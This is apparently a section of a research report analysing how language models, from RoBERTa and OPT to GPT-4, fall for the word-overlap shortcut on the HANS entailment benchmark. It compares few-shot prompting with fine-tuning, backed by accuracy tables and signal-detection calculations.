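The Megatron-Turing researchers attribute the gap to surface similarity. In their explanation, a hypothesis that occurs verbatim in the premise resembles it more than a rearranged one does, which inclines the model towards "entailment". If they are right, copying should raise accuracy on entailment items and lower it on non-entailment items. If the copied items were simply harder, accuracy should fall on both labels.

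The group averages fit the first prediction, but the groups contain different constructions, so it is fairer to compare subcases whose premises contain the same sort of phrase. The table gives the Megatron-Turing model's accuracy.

| Phrase in the premise | Correct label | Hypothesis rearranges or skips words | Hypothesis is an unbroken string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | Non-entailment | 98.5% | 74.5% |
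| Relative clause | Non-entailment | 97.7% | 79.8% |
| Prepositional phrase | Entailment | 69.7% | 91.0% |
| Relative clause | Entailment | 71.0% | 84.1% |
| Nouns joined by "and" | Entailment | 45.6% | 54.6% |

All five rows match what surface similarity predicts. In the third row, "The tourists by the actor recommended the authors" entails "The tourists recommended the authors", and "The authors supported the judges in front of the doctor" entails "The authors supported the judges". Both inferences drop a prepositional phrase, from the middle of the first premise and from the end of the second. Only the second hypothesis is therefore an unbroken string of words from its premise, and accuracy on that type is 21 points higher. Accuracy rises again, to 72.4%, when "and" joins two whole clauses, as in "The lawyer danced, and the judge supported the doctors", and the hypothesis is one of them.

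The two non-entailment rows are weaker evidence that copying itself affects the answer, because their hypotheses also differ in the kind of mistake they contain. The rearranged hypotheses turn the object of an action into the actor, as when "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" becomes "The doctors saw the manager". The copied ones give an action to a bystander, as when "The managers near the scientist resigned" becomes "The scientist resigned". The first kind of mistake may just be easier to notice. The entailment rows do not have this problem and are the best evidence for an effect of copying.

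Surface similarity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because all ten copied non-entailment subcases have high surface similarity, yet the model's accuracy on them ranges from 26% to 81%.

### Sentences that also trip people

Linguists call "The managers heard the secretary resigned" a garden-path sentence because readers may first think the managers heard the secretary, until "resigned" rules that out. The Megatron-Turing researchers note that the subcases their model handles worst often confuse people too, so the errors may come from the difficulty of the sentences rather than from word overlap.

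HANS is hard for people. McCoy and colleagues divided it into 114 categories by construction and key word, and had five crowd workers judge each of 20 sentence pairs per category. The workers got 76% right, compared with 92% for the same population on MNLI, and their errors were spread almost evenly over the two labels. GPT-4, averaged over Mueller and colleagues' three kinds of overlap, got 97% of entailment items and 64% of non-entailment items right. Its overall accuracy was close to the crowd workers', but nearly all its errors were the kind the overlap shortcut produces, where a non-entailment item is labelled as entailment. Difficulty alone does not explain this imbalance. The Megatron-Turing model's errors are evenly spread like the crowd workers', but only because the researchers re-centred its predictions.

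McCoy and colleagues report human scores by label and not by kind of overlap, so it is unknown whether people also do worse on copied hypotheses. Experiments on particular garden-path sentences partly answer this question.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, asked people and 31 models comprehension questions about several difficult constructions, three of which closely match HANS subcases. Each sentence has a version without the ambiguity. For two of the three constructions, the clear version adds the words in brackets below, and for the third it reorders the clauses, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted." None of the demonstrations in the models' few-shot prompts used the tested constructions. The correct answer to every question in the table is "No", and the arrows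 lead from accuracy on the ambiguous version to accuracy on the clear one.

| Sentence and question | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policeman saw (that) the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? | 57% → 71% | 56% → 76% | 45% → 53% |
| The chef (which was) hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | 76% → 98% | 95% → 100% | 65% → 98% |
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | 40% → 27% | 49% → 37% | 32% → 27% |

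All three are OpenAI models, and o3 and GPT-5 ran at their low reasoning setting. People got 30%, 42% and 13% of the ambiguous versions right, in the order of the table. Their task was harder than a HANS annotator's because they saw each word for 0.4 seconds and could not look back.

The chef sentences correspond to the past-participle cases in HANS. Adding two words that make the grammar explicit removes nearly all the errors, so these models can reason correctly about the situation described. The natural explanation is that they misparse the sentences without those words.

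The policeman sentences, which correspond to "heard the secretary resigned", gave a different result. Adding "that" makes the grammar unambiguous and breaks up the string "saw the lights", so it should remove most of the errors if misparsing or copying caused them. But GPT-5's error rate fell only from 55% to 47%, and even o3's was still 24%. Much of the problem must therefore come from the sentences' meaning. A policeman who saw that the lights were off very likely did see the lights, so "Yes" is a reasonable guess about what happened.

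Human difficulty with garden-path sentences also predicts the wrong order of difficulty for the Megatron-Turing model. HANS has sentences like the one about the deer, such as "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager", paired with the hypothesis "The actors presented the professors". People did worst on this type, yet the model got 76.9% of these items right and only 26.2% of the "heard the secretary" items.

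Clearer grammar did not help the three models with the deer sentences. An earlier experiment suggests why. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) varied both the grammar and how plausible the wrong reading was, for instance by replacing the deer with a child. People and models were both more accurate when the wrong reading was implausible, and for people this mattered more than the order of the clauses. On average, people answered 37% of the misleading questions correctly, compared with 95% of simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?"

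The researchers then had models split each sentence into two. Nearly all the models correctly split more than 90% of the clear versions, for example into "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." So models can generally work out the grammar of the clear versions. When they answer that the man hunted the deer, they are probably adding a plausible guess to a correct parse.

This matters for HANS because its nouns can plausibly be either the subject or the object of its verbs. A false hypothesis therefore always describes something that could well have happened, and people and models do worst on hypotheses like that.

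### "Or", "unless" and "probably"

Most of the constituent items, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", are easy to parse. As McCoy and colleagues point out, every constituent subcase depends on what a particular word implies. Each subcase also has a counterpart with nearly the same grammar but a different key word, so comparing the two shows how much that word affects a model's answers. The table gives the share of hypotheses that the Megatron-Turing model accepted in each subcase, along with one of the several key words the subcase uses.

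| The hypothesis is | Accepted when it follows | Accepted when it does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The clause after an adverb | "Certainly": 93% | "Probably": 30% |
| The clause after a verb | "remembered that": 82% | "said that": 21% |
| The first clause, after a conjunction | "Because": 79% | "Unless": 19% |
| One of two joined clauses | "and": 72% | "or": 44% |
| The second clause, after a first clause with a conjunction | "Although": 55% | "Unless": 35% |

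A system that only checked for copied clauses would accept everything in both columns, but the model distinguished the key words in every row, by about 60 points in the first three and by 20 to 30 in the last two. In the last row, it rejected 45% of hypotheses that are plainly entailed, such as "The judges danced" from "Although the secretaries slept, the judges danced". The overlap shortcut would accept all of these, so the model's difficulty with this row is not mainly an overlap problem. It seems to have trouble determining what the conjunction in the first clause implies about the second.

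Other models have trouble with such words outside HANS. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, took sentences from web pages and made each into a premise by adding one of nine adverbs of uncertainty, such as "allegedly" or "supposedly". The hypothesis is the original sentence, and the correct label is always "neutral". Without demonstrations, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered "entailment" for 61% of the pairs, and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 did so for 90%. In a sample of 100 pairs, the majority answer of three crowd workers matched the label every time.

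Basmov and colleagues argue that overlap is not responsible here, although these hypotheses also consist of the premise's words. In another experiment, they put premises inside a longer sentence, changing "She planted blue and purple pansies in the flower bed" to "I think she planted blue and purple pansies in the flower bed". The hypothesis "She planted pansies in the flower bed" no longer follows, but ChatGPT's "entailment" answers rose from 43% to 60% on one set of such pairs. They reason that the longer premise has less in common with the hypothesis, so a model that relied on overlap should have answered "entailment" less often.

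If overlap is measured as the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise, it stays the same when the premise gets longer. The argument still works in a weaker form, because unchanged overlap cannot explain a rise of 17 points. ChatGPT apparently failed to account for how "I think" changes a claim, or treated it as a sign of agreement. GPT-4's figure on the same pairs moved in the right direction, from 70% to 44%, but the correct figure is zero.

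### How many labels are open to dispute

If HANS wrongly labels a hypothesis as non-entailment, a model that accepts it is not making a mistake. Three linguists tried the test for McCoy and colleagues, and each judged one item from every category, 114 in all. Their 97% accuracy means they disagreed with the HANS label in about 10 of 342 judgments. Disputed labels therefore cannot explain why GPT-4 got about half of the copied non-entailment items wrong. But each subcase received only about 11 judgments on average, so a single construction could have many doubtful labels without affecting the total much.

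Whether a label is doubtful also depends on how strictly one takes "follows". Amouyal and colleagues say that the accurate answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is "Not necessarily", although their yes-or-no test counts "No" as correct. HANS avoids this problem because its non-entailment label includes "not necessarily". But a model that takes "follows" to mean "is most likely true" may well accept that the managers heard the secretary, since the secretary could have told them about the resignation.

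### Which explanation fits which construction

The table covers the ten subcases in which a hypothesis copied from the premise does not follow from it, with the copied words in italics. The accuracies are for the Megatron-Turing model. The explanations also draw on the experiments with other models, so they are judgements about what is most likely, not direct measurements of this model.

| Premise | Accuracy | Best-supported explanation besides copying |
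|---|---|---|
| *The managers heard the secretary* resigned. | 26.2% | A plausible guess, and a label open to dispute |
| *The senators paid in the office* danced. | 47.1% | Misparsing |
| The judges resigned, or *the athletes mentioned the author*. | 55.9% | The meaning of "or" |
| Unless the authors saw the students, *the doctors helped the bankers*. | 65.1% | The meaning of "if" and "unless" |
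| Probably *the artists saw the authors*. | 70.2% | The meaning of the adverb |
| The managers near *the scientist resigned*. | 74.5% | None needed |
| Before *the actors presented the professors* advised the manager. | 76.9% | Misparsing, or a plausible guess |
| The tourists said that *the lawyer saw the banker*. | 79.5% | The meaning of the verb |
| The secretary that admired *the senator saw the actor*. | 79.8% | None needed |
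| Unless *the senators ran*, the professors recommended the doctor. | 80.6% | The meaning of "if" and "unless" |

The two constructions marked "None needed" have ordinary grammar and a clear label, and no single word decides the answer. Copying is their only obvious difficulty. The model got 77% of these items right on average, compared with 98% of the corresponding rearranged items, so copying may account for a drop of roughly 20 points in this model. The constructions with scores near or below 50% are also difficult for a second reason.

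## Few-shot prompting compared with no examples and with training on them

Most of the errors on copied hypotheses came from models with demonstrations in their prompts. Those tests cannot show whether the demonstrations helped or hurt, because that requires testing the same model with and without them. Another question is whether the examples would help more as training data than in a prompt.

### How Shortcut Suite tests a model with and without demonstrations

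Shortcut Suite lets us compare prompts with and without examples. Yuan and colleagues added three random MNLI demonstrations to their best zero-shot prompt, keeping the wording of the instruction the same. They ran both versions on HANS items for each kind of overlap, with the sentence templates equally represented.

It is unclear how Yuan and colleagues reduced three labels to two in the test. The prompt they print in full asks for one of MNLI's three labels, but they do not say whether they then followed the usual rule of counting "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. The rule can change the result. If a model gives entailment a probability of 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25, taking the most probable label gives "entailment", but adding the last two probabilities gives "non-entailment" with 0.60.

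The sample size for the commercial models is also uncertain. Yuan and colleagues describe 3,000 items for each kind of overlap and mention no smaller sample. But all twelve few-shot HANS scores for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 match multiples of 1/150. For example, 38.7% is 58 out of 150, and 93.3% is 140 out of 150. With 1,500 items per label, only about one score in six would match by chance. These two models were therefore probably tested on about 150 items per label, so a score near 40% has a 95% interval of about 8 points either side. Several of their zero-shot scores do not match multiples of 1/150, so the zero-shot and few-shot prompts were probably not tested on identical items.

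### Demonstrations mostly changed the lean

The table covers four models from 2023: the two from OpenAI, Google's Gemini-Pro and the small open model Mistral-7B. In each cell, the first value is zero-shot and the second is few-shot. The accuracies are percentages, and the last three columns are calculated from them. As before, d′ measures how well a model distinguishes the two labels, and a negative c means a bias towards "entailment".

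| Model | Kind of overlap | Entailment right | Non-entailment right | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Lexical overlap | 69.5 → 93.3 | 83.8 → 38.7 | 76.7 → 66.0 | 1.50 → 1.21 | +0.24 → −0.89 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Subsequence | 58.6 → 91.3 | 58.3 → 23.3 | 58.5 → 57.3 | 0.43 → 0.63 | 0.00 → −1.04 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Constituent | 67.5 → 96.7 | 40.2 → 9.3 | 53.9 → 53.0 | 0.21 → 0.52 | −0.35 → −1.58 |
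| GPT-4 | Lexical overlap | 96.7 → 96.7 | 100.0 → 99.3 | 98.4 → 98.0 | above 4 | unreliable |
| GPT-4 | Subsequence | 95.8 → 91.3 | 73.5 → 71.3 | 84.7 → 81.3 | 2.36 → 1.92 | −0.55 → −0.40 |
| GPT-4 | Constituent | 96.7 → 94.0 | 80.0 → 92.0 | 88.4 → 93.0 | 2.68 → 2.96 | −0.50 → −0.07 |
| Gemini-Pro | Lexical overlap | 81.3 → 95.3 | 97.7 → 92.9 | 89.5 → 94.1 | 2.88 → 3.14 | +0.55 → −0.10 |
| Gemini-Pro | Subsequence | 88.6 → 94.0 | 48.6 → 37.0 | 68.6 → 65.5 | 1.17 → 1.22 | −0.62 → −0.94 |
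| Gemini-Pro | Constituent | 77.9 → 95.8 | 47.2 → 30.4 | 62.6 → 63.1 | 0.70 → 1.22 | −0.42 → −1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | Lexical overlap | 53.9 → 84.4 | 96.2 → 84.7 | 75.1 → 84.6 | 1.87 → 2.03 | +0.84 → +0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | Subsequence | 57.9 → 73.3 | 73.9 → 57.7 | 65.9 → 65.5 | 0.84 → 0.82 | +0.22 → −0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | Constituent | 48.8 → 72.1 | 75.9 → 48.0 | 62.4 → 60.1 | 0.67 → 0.54 | +0.37 → −0.32 |

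GPT-4's lexical overlap scores are too close to 100% for a precise d′ or c.

Averaged over the twelve rows, the demonstrations lowered non-entailment accuracy by 16 points and raised entailment accuracy by 15. Balanced accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on average. Yuan and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompts generally do worse than zero-shot ones. For these four models on HANS, that is true for the non-entailment items but not for the two labels combined.

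GPT-3.5-Turbo's lexical overlap scores show how much a change of lean can do. The definitions of d′ and c can be turned around to give the accuracies:

entailment accuracy = Φ(d′ ÷ 2 − c)

non-entailment accuracy = Φ(d′ ÷ 2 + c)

Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Without demonstrations, the second formula gives a non-entailment accuracy of Φ(0.75 + 0.24), or 84%. If the demonstrations had changed only the lean, d′ would have stayed at 1.50 and c would have moved to −0.89, giving an accuracy of Φ(0.75 − 0.89), or about 44%. The model scored 38.7%, so the change of lean accounts for about 40 of the 45 points it lost.

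The same calculation applies to balanced accuracy, which fell by 10.7 points. A model with no lean would score Φ(d′ ÷ 2) on each label, which is 77% for the zero-shot d′ and 73% for the few-shot one. Poorer discrimination therefore explains between 4 and 5 points of the fall, and the stronger lean explains the other 6. The loss of discrimination may itself be due to chance. The two d′ values differ by 0.29, but with 150 items per label, the few-shot value has a standard error of about 0.19, and the zero-shot value has an error of its own.

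GPT-3.5-Turbo's d′ rose slightly on the two copied kinds of overlap, although its non-entailment accuracy fell by 35 and 31 points. These rises are also small enough to be due to chance. The change in c is too large to be due to chance, since it exceeds 1 for every kind of overlap and has a standard error of about 0.1.

Demonstrations also made Mistral-7B answer "entailment" more often, but this improved its performance on the lexical overlap items. Without demonstrations, it rejected nearly half of the entailed hypotheses. Demonstrations removed almost all of this bias toward "non-entailment" and raised balanced accuracy by 9.5 points. Accuracy on non-entailment items still fell from 96.2% to 84.7%, which would look like growing reliance on the shortcut without the results for entailment items.

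GPT-4 did not shift towards "entailment" on either kind of copied hypothesis, and on constituents it lost most of its earlier bias towards that answer. LLaMA2-Chat-70B shifted so far towards "entailment" that it accepted nearly every hypothesis.

### Whether the models picked up the lean from the examples

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models acquire biases from the demonstrations. The table gives this some support, because c moved towards "entailment" in all nine rows for GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini-Pro and Mistral-7B. An unbalanced set of demonstrations could be the cause, as it could for ChatGLM3-6B, but the demonstrations' labels are unknown. If every test item came with the same three demonstrations, a single unbalanced draw could have pushed all three models towards "entailment". Testing several draws with known labels would show whether MNLI demonstrations generally have this effect.

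Part of the change may also come from a bias the models had before they saw any demonstrations. In the zero-shot test, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mistral-7B chose "neutral" too often on the ordinary MNLI items. Under the usual conversion rule, "neutral" counts as correct on half of HANS. Demonstrations that make the models choose it less often will therefore lower the non-entailment score, even if the models rely no more on overlap than before. This explanation fits Mistral-7B well, since its accuracy on ordinary MNLI rose from 49.4% to 63.9%. It cannot be the whole explanation for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which already leaned towards "entailment" on constituents and leaned much further that way after demonstrations.

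Yuan and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5-Turbo demonstrations from the same shortcut dataset as the test items. They report that these prompts worked better than the MNLI ones but still worse than no demonstrations, and infer that shortcuts from pre-training outweigh what the examples can teach. Their scores do not bear this out:

| Demonstrations for GPT-3.5-Turbo | Lexical overlap, balanced accuracy | Subsequence, balanced accuracy | Constituent, balanced accuracy |
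|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 58.5% | 53.9% |
| From MNLI | 66.0% | 57.3% | 53.0% |
| From HANS | 88.3% | 69.0% | 58.7% |

With HANS demonstrations, the model had higher balanced accuracy than it did zero-shot on every kind of overlap. Its accuracy fell only on the non-entailment items for subsequences (from 58.3% to 56.3%) and constituents (from 40.2% to 35.0%), and it rose far more on the entailment items for those two kinds. On lexical overlap, its d′ rose from 1.50 to 2.39, so the improvement there was more than a shift in bias toward one answer. Demonstrations can therefore help this model distinguish entailment from non-entailment, at least when the demonstrations resemble the test items.

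### A smaller gap is not a higher score

In an early comparison, prompting did better than fine-tuning. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, prompted code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family, with 16 random MNLI demonstrations. They compared it with BERT and RoBERTa models of about 350 million weights, fine-tuned on MNLI, and measured robustness by how far accuracy fell from MNLI to HANS.

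The prompted model's score fell by far the least, 2.3 points compared with 12.0 for RoBERTa, but this was because it started from a lower score. RoBERTa still did slightly better on HANS itself, with 77.1% against 75.3%.

The two tests also have different chance levels, 33.3% for MNLI and 50% for HANS. By this measure a system that guessed at random would look more robust than any of the models, since its accuracy would rise by 16.7 points. One way to put the tests on a common scale is to ask how much of the distance from chance to a perfect score a model covers:

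score above chance = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

| Model | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Fall | MNLI above chance | HANS above chance | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 86.2% | 71.4% | 14.8 | 79.3% | 42.8% | 36.5 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.1% | 77.1% | 12.0 | 83.7% | 54.2% | 29.5 |
| code-davinci-002, 16 demonstrations | 77.6% | 75.3% | 2.3 | 66.4% | 50.6% | 15.8 |

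The prompted model's score still falls the least, so it keeps more of its MNLI performance than the fine-tuned models do, but the fall is now about 16 points instead of 2.

Si and colleagues give the prompted model's HANS scores by kind and label in an appendix:

| Kind of overlap | Entailment right | Non-entailment right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9% | 96.9% | 3.04 | +0.35 |
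| Subsequence | 84.0% | 53.7% | 1.09 | −0.45 |
| Constituent | 87.2% | 42.2% | 0.94 | −0.67 |

The prompted model again handles rearranged hypotheses well and copied ones badly. The overall score is still 75.3% because high scores on lexical overlap offset the low scores on the copied kinds. Si and colleagues note that scores on the copied kinds differ between the labels, and they suspect that pre-training causes the difference.

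They do not break down the RoBERTa score in the same way, but the RoBERTa model that Ravuru and Srivastava trained had a similar overall score, 74.5%. It averaged about 50% on the non-entailment items, so it must have got about 98.5% of the entailment items right. The prompted model, code-davinci-002, averaged 64% on the non-entailment items and 86% on the entailment items, so it made fewer of the errors that the overlap shortcut produces but rejected more valid hypotheses.

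Prompting had its clearest advantage on PAWS, a difficult test of whether two questions ask the same thing. Its pairs share nearly all their words, as in "Who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama?" and "Who pays for Obama's campaigning for Hillary?" The prompted model scored 73.7% on PAWS with 16 demonstrations from QQP, a set of ordinary question pairs from the website Quora. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on QQP, scored 39.5% on PAWS, although it did better than the prompted model on QQP itself (89.0% against 83.5%).

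Whether 73.7% is a good score on PAWS depends on the mix of labels, which Si and colleagues do not report. If 70% of the pairs were not duplicates, always answering "not a duplicate" would score 70%. With four demonstrations instead of 16, the model did better on PAWS (80.5%) but worse on QQP (78.2%). This could be because the model was more inclined to answer "not a duplicate", or because it actually read the questions differently.

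Other models did not get the same benefit from prompting. Text-davinci-001, a GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights, scored 42.4% on PAWS with 16 demonstrations, close to the fine-tuned models. The much smaller text-curie-001 scored 40.1% on QQP and 32.1% on PAWS. This drop of 8.0 points is smaller than code-davinci-002's 9.8, but text-curie-001 scored far lower on both tests.

### Few-shot fine-tuning is not few-shot prompting

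Si and colleagues compared a very large model given 16 examples in its prompt with small models trained on a whole dataset. Their results could reflect the size of the model, the number of examples or the method. Few-shot fine-tuning helps separate these explanations because it trains a model on as few examples as a prompt might contain.

Few-shot fine-tuning is easy to confuse with few-shot prompting, especially because researchers often write the training examples as prompts. In prompt-based fine-tuning, a premise and hypothesis might become "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned." The model fills the blank with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", which stand for the three labels. Training adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely. At test time, the model sees the new item without any demonstrations.

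In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-large in this way on 16 to 512 MNLI examples per label. They drew five training sets of each size and reported the median result. Before training, the model scored 51.1% on MNLI and 62.6% on HANS. Training on 512 examples per label raised MNLI accuracy to 84.3% but lowered HANS accuracy to 54.8%. On the lexical overlap cases, the trained model accepted 100% of the correct hypotheses but rejected fewer than 10% of the false ones.

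A general lean towards "entailment" cannot explain these errors, because it would also have ruined the MNLI score.

It is less clear that the model was robust before training. Utama and colleagues point out that its zero-shot score was higher on HANS than on MNLI, but this comparison also ignores the different chance levels of the two datasets. As a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, the model's zero-shot results were 26.7% on MNLI and 25.2% on HANS, so it had a little ability on both tasks, and about the same amount. After training, the MNLI figure rose to 76.5% and the HANS figure fell to 9.6%.

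Utama and colleagues explain the change as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys something useful that a model had already learned. To test this, they added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pre-trained values:

loss = α × (error on the examples) + (1 − α) × (λ ÷ 2) × Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Each θᵢ is a weight during training, and θᵢ* is its value before training. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, while α rises during training so that the examples gradually have more influence. With the penalty, HANS accuracy after 512 examples per label was 60.2% instead of 54.8%, but the MNLI score was 1.6 points lower. The HANS gain recovers most of the 7.8 points that ordinary training lost, which supports the view that the original weights encoded something useful.

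The researchers also varied how many times the model went through the same examples. Non-entailment accuracy dropped almost immediately and then levelled off, so they attribute the drop more to the number of examples than to the number of training steps.

Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, found a similar pattern with only 16 examples per label (48 in total). They call their RoBERTa-large model "few-shot prompt-based", but they also fine-tuned it, so their results are not about few-shot prompting as this report uses the term. They trained three copies on MNLI and three on SNLI, and averaged each group's accuracy over the three kinds of overlap.

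| Training examples | Entailment right | Non-entailment right | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 from MNLI | 98.7% | 7.4% | 53.1% | 0.78 | −1.84 |
| 48 from SNLI | 91.3% | 31.7% | 61.5% | 0.88 | −0.92 |

The SNLI models got four times as many non-entailment items right as the MNLI models, but their d′ was hardly any higher. The main difference was that they were less likely to answer "entailment". Kavumba and colleagues found that the MNLI models failed even on pairs that simply swap subject and object, such as "The student saw the managers" and "The managers saw the student".

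These 48 examples can hardly have taught the models much about full overlap. Full-overlap pairs are so rare in MNLI that roughly three out of four random sets of 48 would contain none. Either the models extended a pattern from pairs with partial overlap, or training brought out a tendency they had acquired in pre-training. Utama and colleagues' largest training sets, of 1,536 examples, would contain on average about eight full-overlap pairs in which the shortcut works and one in which it fails.

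### The same models, prompted and fine-tuned

RoBERTa-large has only about 350 million weights, so neither fine-tuning study shows what would happen to a model large enough for few-shot prompting to work well. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on the same seven models from Meta's open OPT family, which had between 125 million and 30 billion weights. Each model received 16 examples, either as demonstrations or as training data. The examples came from MNLI without its neutral pairs, or from the two-label set RTE. The researchers repeated the test with ten sets of examples and measured accuracy on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

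The table shows how many points higher each fine-tuned model scored than the prompted model of the same size. It omits the two smallest models because their scores differed by at most about a point between the two methods.

| Weights in the model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
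| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting at nearly every model size, so it does not necessarily make a model more prone to the overlap shortcut. Mosbach and colleagues argue that Si and colleagues' result holds for the models Si and colleagues compared, not for the two methods in general. Comparing the largest prompted OPT model with the smallest fine-tuned one would make prompting look 11 points better on RTE. Those two models differ in size, as code-davinci-002 and RoBERTa do, though by less.

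Fine-tuning's large advantages in the middle of the table partly reflect how badly prompting worked. The prompted models with up to 6.7 billion weights all had nearly the same HANS accuracy, close to what always giving the same answer would achieve. If that accuracy was 50%, the RTE differences imply that the 30-billion-weight model scored about 61% with prompting and 59% with fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned model, with 13 billion weights, would have scored about 64%, so none of these models handled lexical overlap reliably.

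The results also depend on when training stops, because a fine-tuned model's HANS accuracy can change a great deal during training. In some runs it changed sharply after about 75 steps. The table uses the saved versions that did best on ordinary test items from RTE or MNLI, which is a fair choice for someone without an overlap test. When Mosbach and colleagues instead chose the versions that did best on HANS, even some smaller models did well.

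This affects their main conclusion. They write that fine-tuning beat prompting for the 30-billion-weight model. The table shows no advantage at that size, although the claim fits the results for versions chosen on HANS. They found that 50 HANS examples were enough to pick a good version, so choosing this way is practical. But it gives fine-tuning 50 relevant examples that the prompted model never sees, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's results suggest that HANS examples can help a prompted model too.

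Mosbach and colleagues disagree with Utama and colleagues about the effect of more training data. As the number of examples grew, the smallest OPT models improved on ordinary items but stayed poor on HANS, much as RoBERTa-large had in the earlier study, while the larger OPT models improved on both. Mosbach and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier result to RoBERTa-large's size. OPT and RoBERTa also differ in design and pre-training, so size may not be the only reason, but the pattern within the OPT family supports their explanation.

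They found a similar advantage for fine-tuning in a second model family, Pythia, using RTE examples. Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting were level at 2.8 billion parameters, but fine-tuning was ahead by 8 points at 6.9 billion and by 6 at 12 billion.

Mosbach and colleagues tested only lexical overlap, after preliminary tests showed similar trends on the other kinds, and they report overall accuracy without splitting it by label. Their gains could therefore come from better discrimination, a weaker bias toward one label, or both. OPT was also a much weaker model than the one Si and colleagues prompted. With MNLI demonstrations, the largest version of OPT averaged 71.4% on MNLI with the neutral pairs removed, where guessing gives about 50%. On the lexical overlap items of HANS, code-davinci-002 had a balanced accuracy of 92.4%, about 30 points above the highest accuracy that the RTE differences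 imply for OPT. Mosbach and colleagues left out GPT-3 because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains the model, so they could not have made the comparison fair.

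## What the demonstrations contain

Demonstrations can teach the overlap shortcut, leave it untested or contradict it, depending on what they contain. GPT-3.5-Turbo told the two labels apart better with HANS demonstrations than with MNLI ones.

### Three prompts with four demonstrations

Each of the invented prompts below has two demonstrations per label, and "True" again stands for entailment.

| Prompt | Premise | Hypothesis | Answer | Overlap |
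|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. | Tourists helped the lawyer. | True | 1 |
| A | The actor was paid by the judge. | The judge paid the actor. | True | 1 |
| A | The doctor called the artist. | The doctor was asleep. | False | 0.5 |
| A | The senator ran. | The banker danced. | False | 0.33 |
| B | The judge bought a poodle. | The judge bought a dog. | True | 0.8 |
| B | The artist owns a violin. | The artist owns a piano. | False | 0.8 |
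| B | The doctor sprinted home. | The doctor ran home. | True | 0.75 |
| B | The lawyer walked home. | The lawyer drove home. | False | 0.75 |
| C | The actor was paid by the judge. | The judge paid the actor. | True | 1 |
| C | The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | False | 1 |
| C | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. | The actor slept. | True | 1 |
| C | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | False | 1 |

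Two rules fit every example in prompt A. One is to answer "True" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, and the other is to answer "True" if every word in the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The examples don't favor either rule, so which one the model follows depends on what it learned in pre-training.

In prompt B, overlap is the same for both labels, so it cannot predict the answer. But no hypothesis has full overlap, so a model could learn from this prompt to compare "poodle" with "dog" and still accept any hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise. Random MNLI demonstrations usually have the same gap because they rarely include a full-overlap pair.

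Two of the four demonstrations in Prompt C are counterexamples to the shortcut. A model could still get them right without using the meaning of the sentences. It could learn that "before" goes with "True" and "if" with "False", and that the two nouns in a passive sentence have to swap places. Those rules would work on many similar sentences but would not help with "The senator near the lawyer danced".

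### Demonstrations that share the test item's construction

The Megatron-Turing researchers usually kept examples of the test item's subcase out of the prompt. When they allowed such examples, accuracy rose substantially as they added demonstrations. Without them, more demonstrations generally lowered accuracy, and most of the versions saved during training did best with two. The exception was the version trained longest, on 270 billion tokens, which benefited even from examples of other constructions. The researchers speculate that extra examples distract weaker models from the test item.

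If the unrestricted demonstrations came evenly from all 30 subcases, the chance that at least one of n demonstrations matched the test item would be

chance of a match = 1 − (29 ÷ 30)ⁿ

The chance that a prompt contains at least one matching example is 7% with two demonstrations and 66% with 32. Even a prompt with 32 demonstrations would contain only about one matching example on average, so a single close match may help a lot.

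The Megatron-Turing researchers conclude that few-shot prompting does not automatically prevent overfitting to a narrow distribution. A prompted model does best when the demonstrations resemble the test items, just as a fine-tuned model does best when its training data resembles them. This contradicts the stronger reading of Brown and colleagues' argument, which is that leaving the weights unchanged is enough to prevent such overfitting.

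The comparison does not show whether the matching examples taught the model a rule of grammar. Every item in a HANS subcase has the same correct label, so a matching demonstration always includes the test item's answer. Suppose the prompt contains the premise "The senator near the lawyer danced" with the hypothesis "The lawyer danced", labelled "False". If the test item pairs "The managers near the scientist resigned" with "The scientist resigned", the model only has to recognize the template and copy the label.

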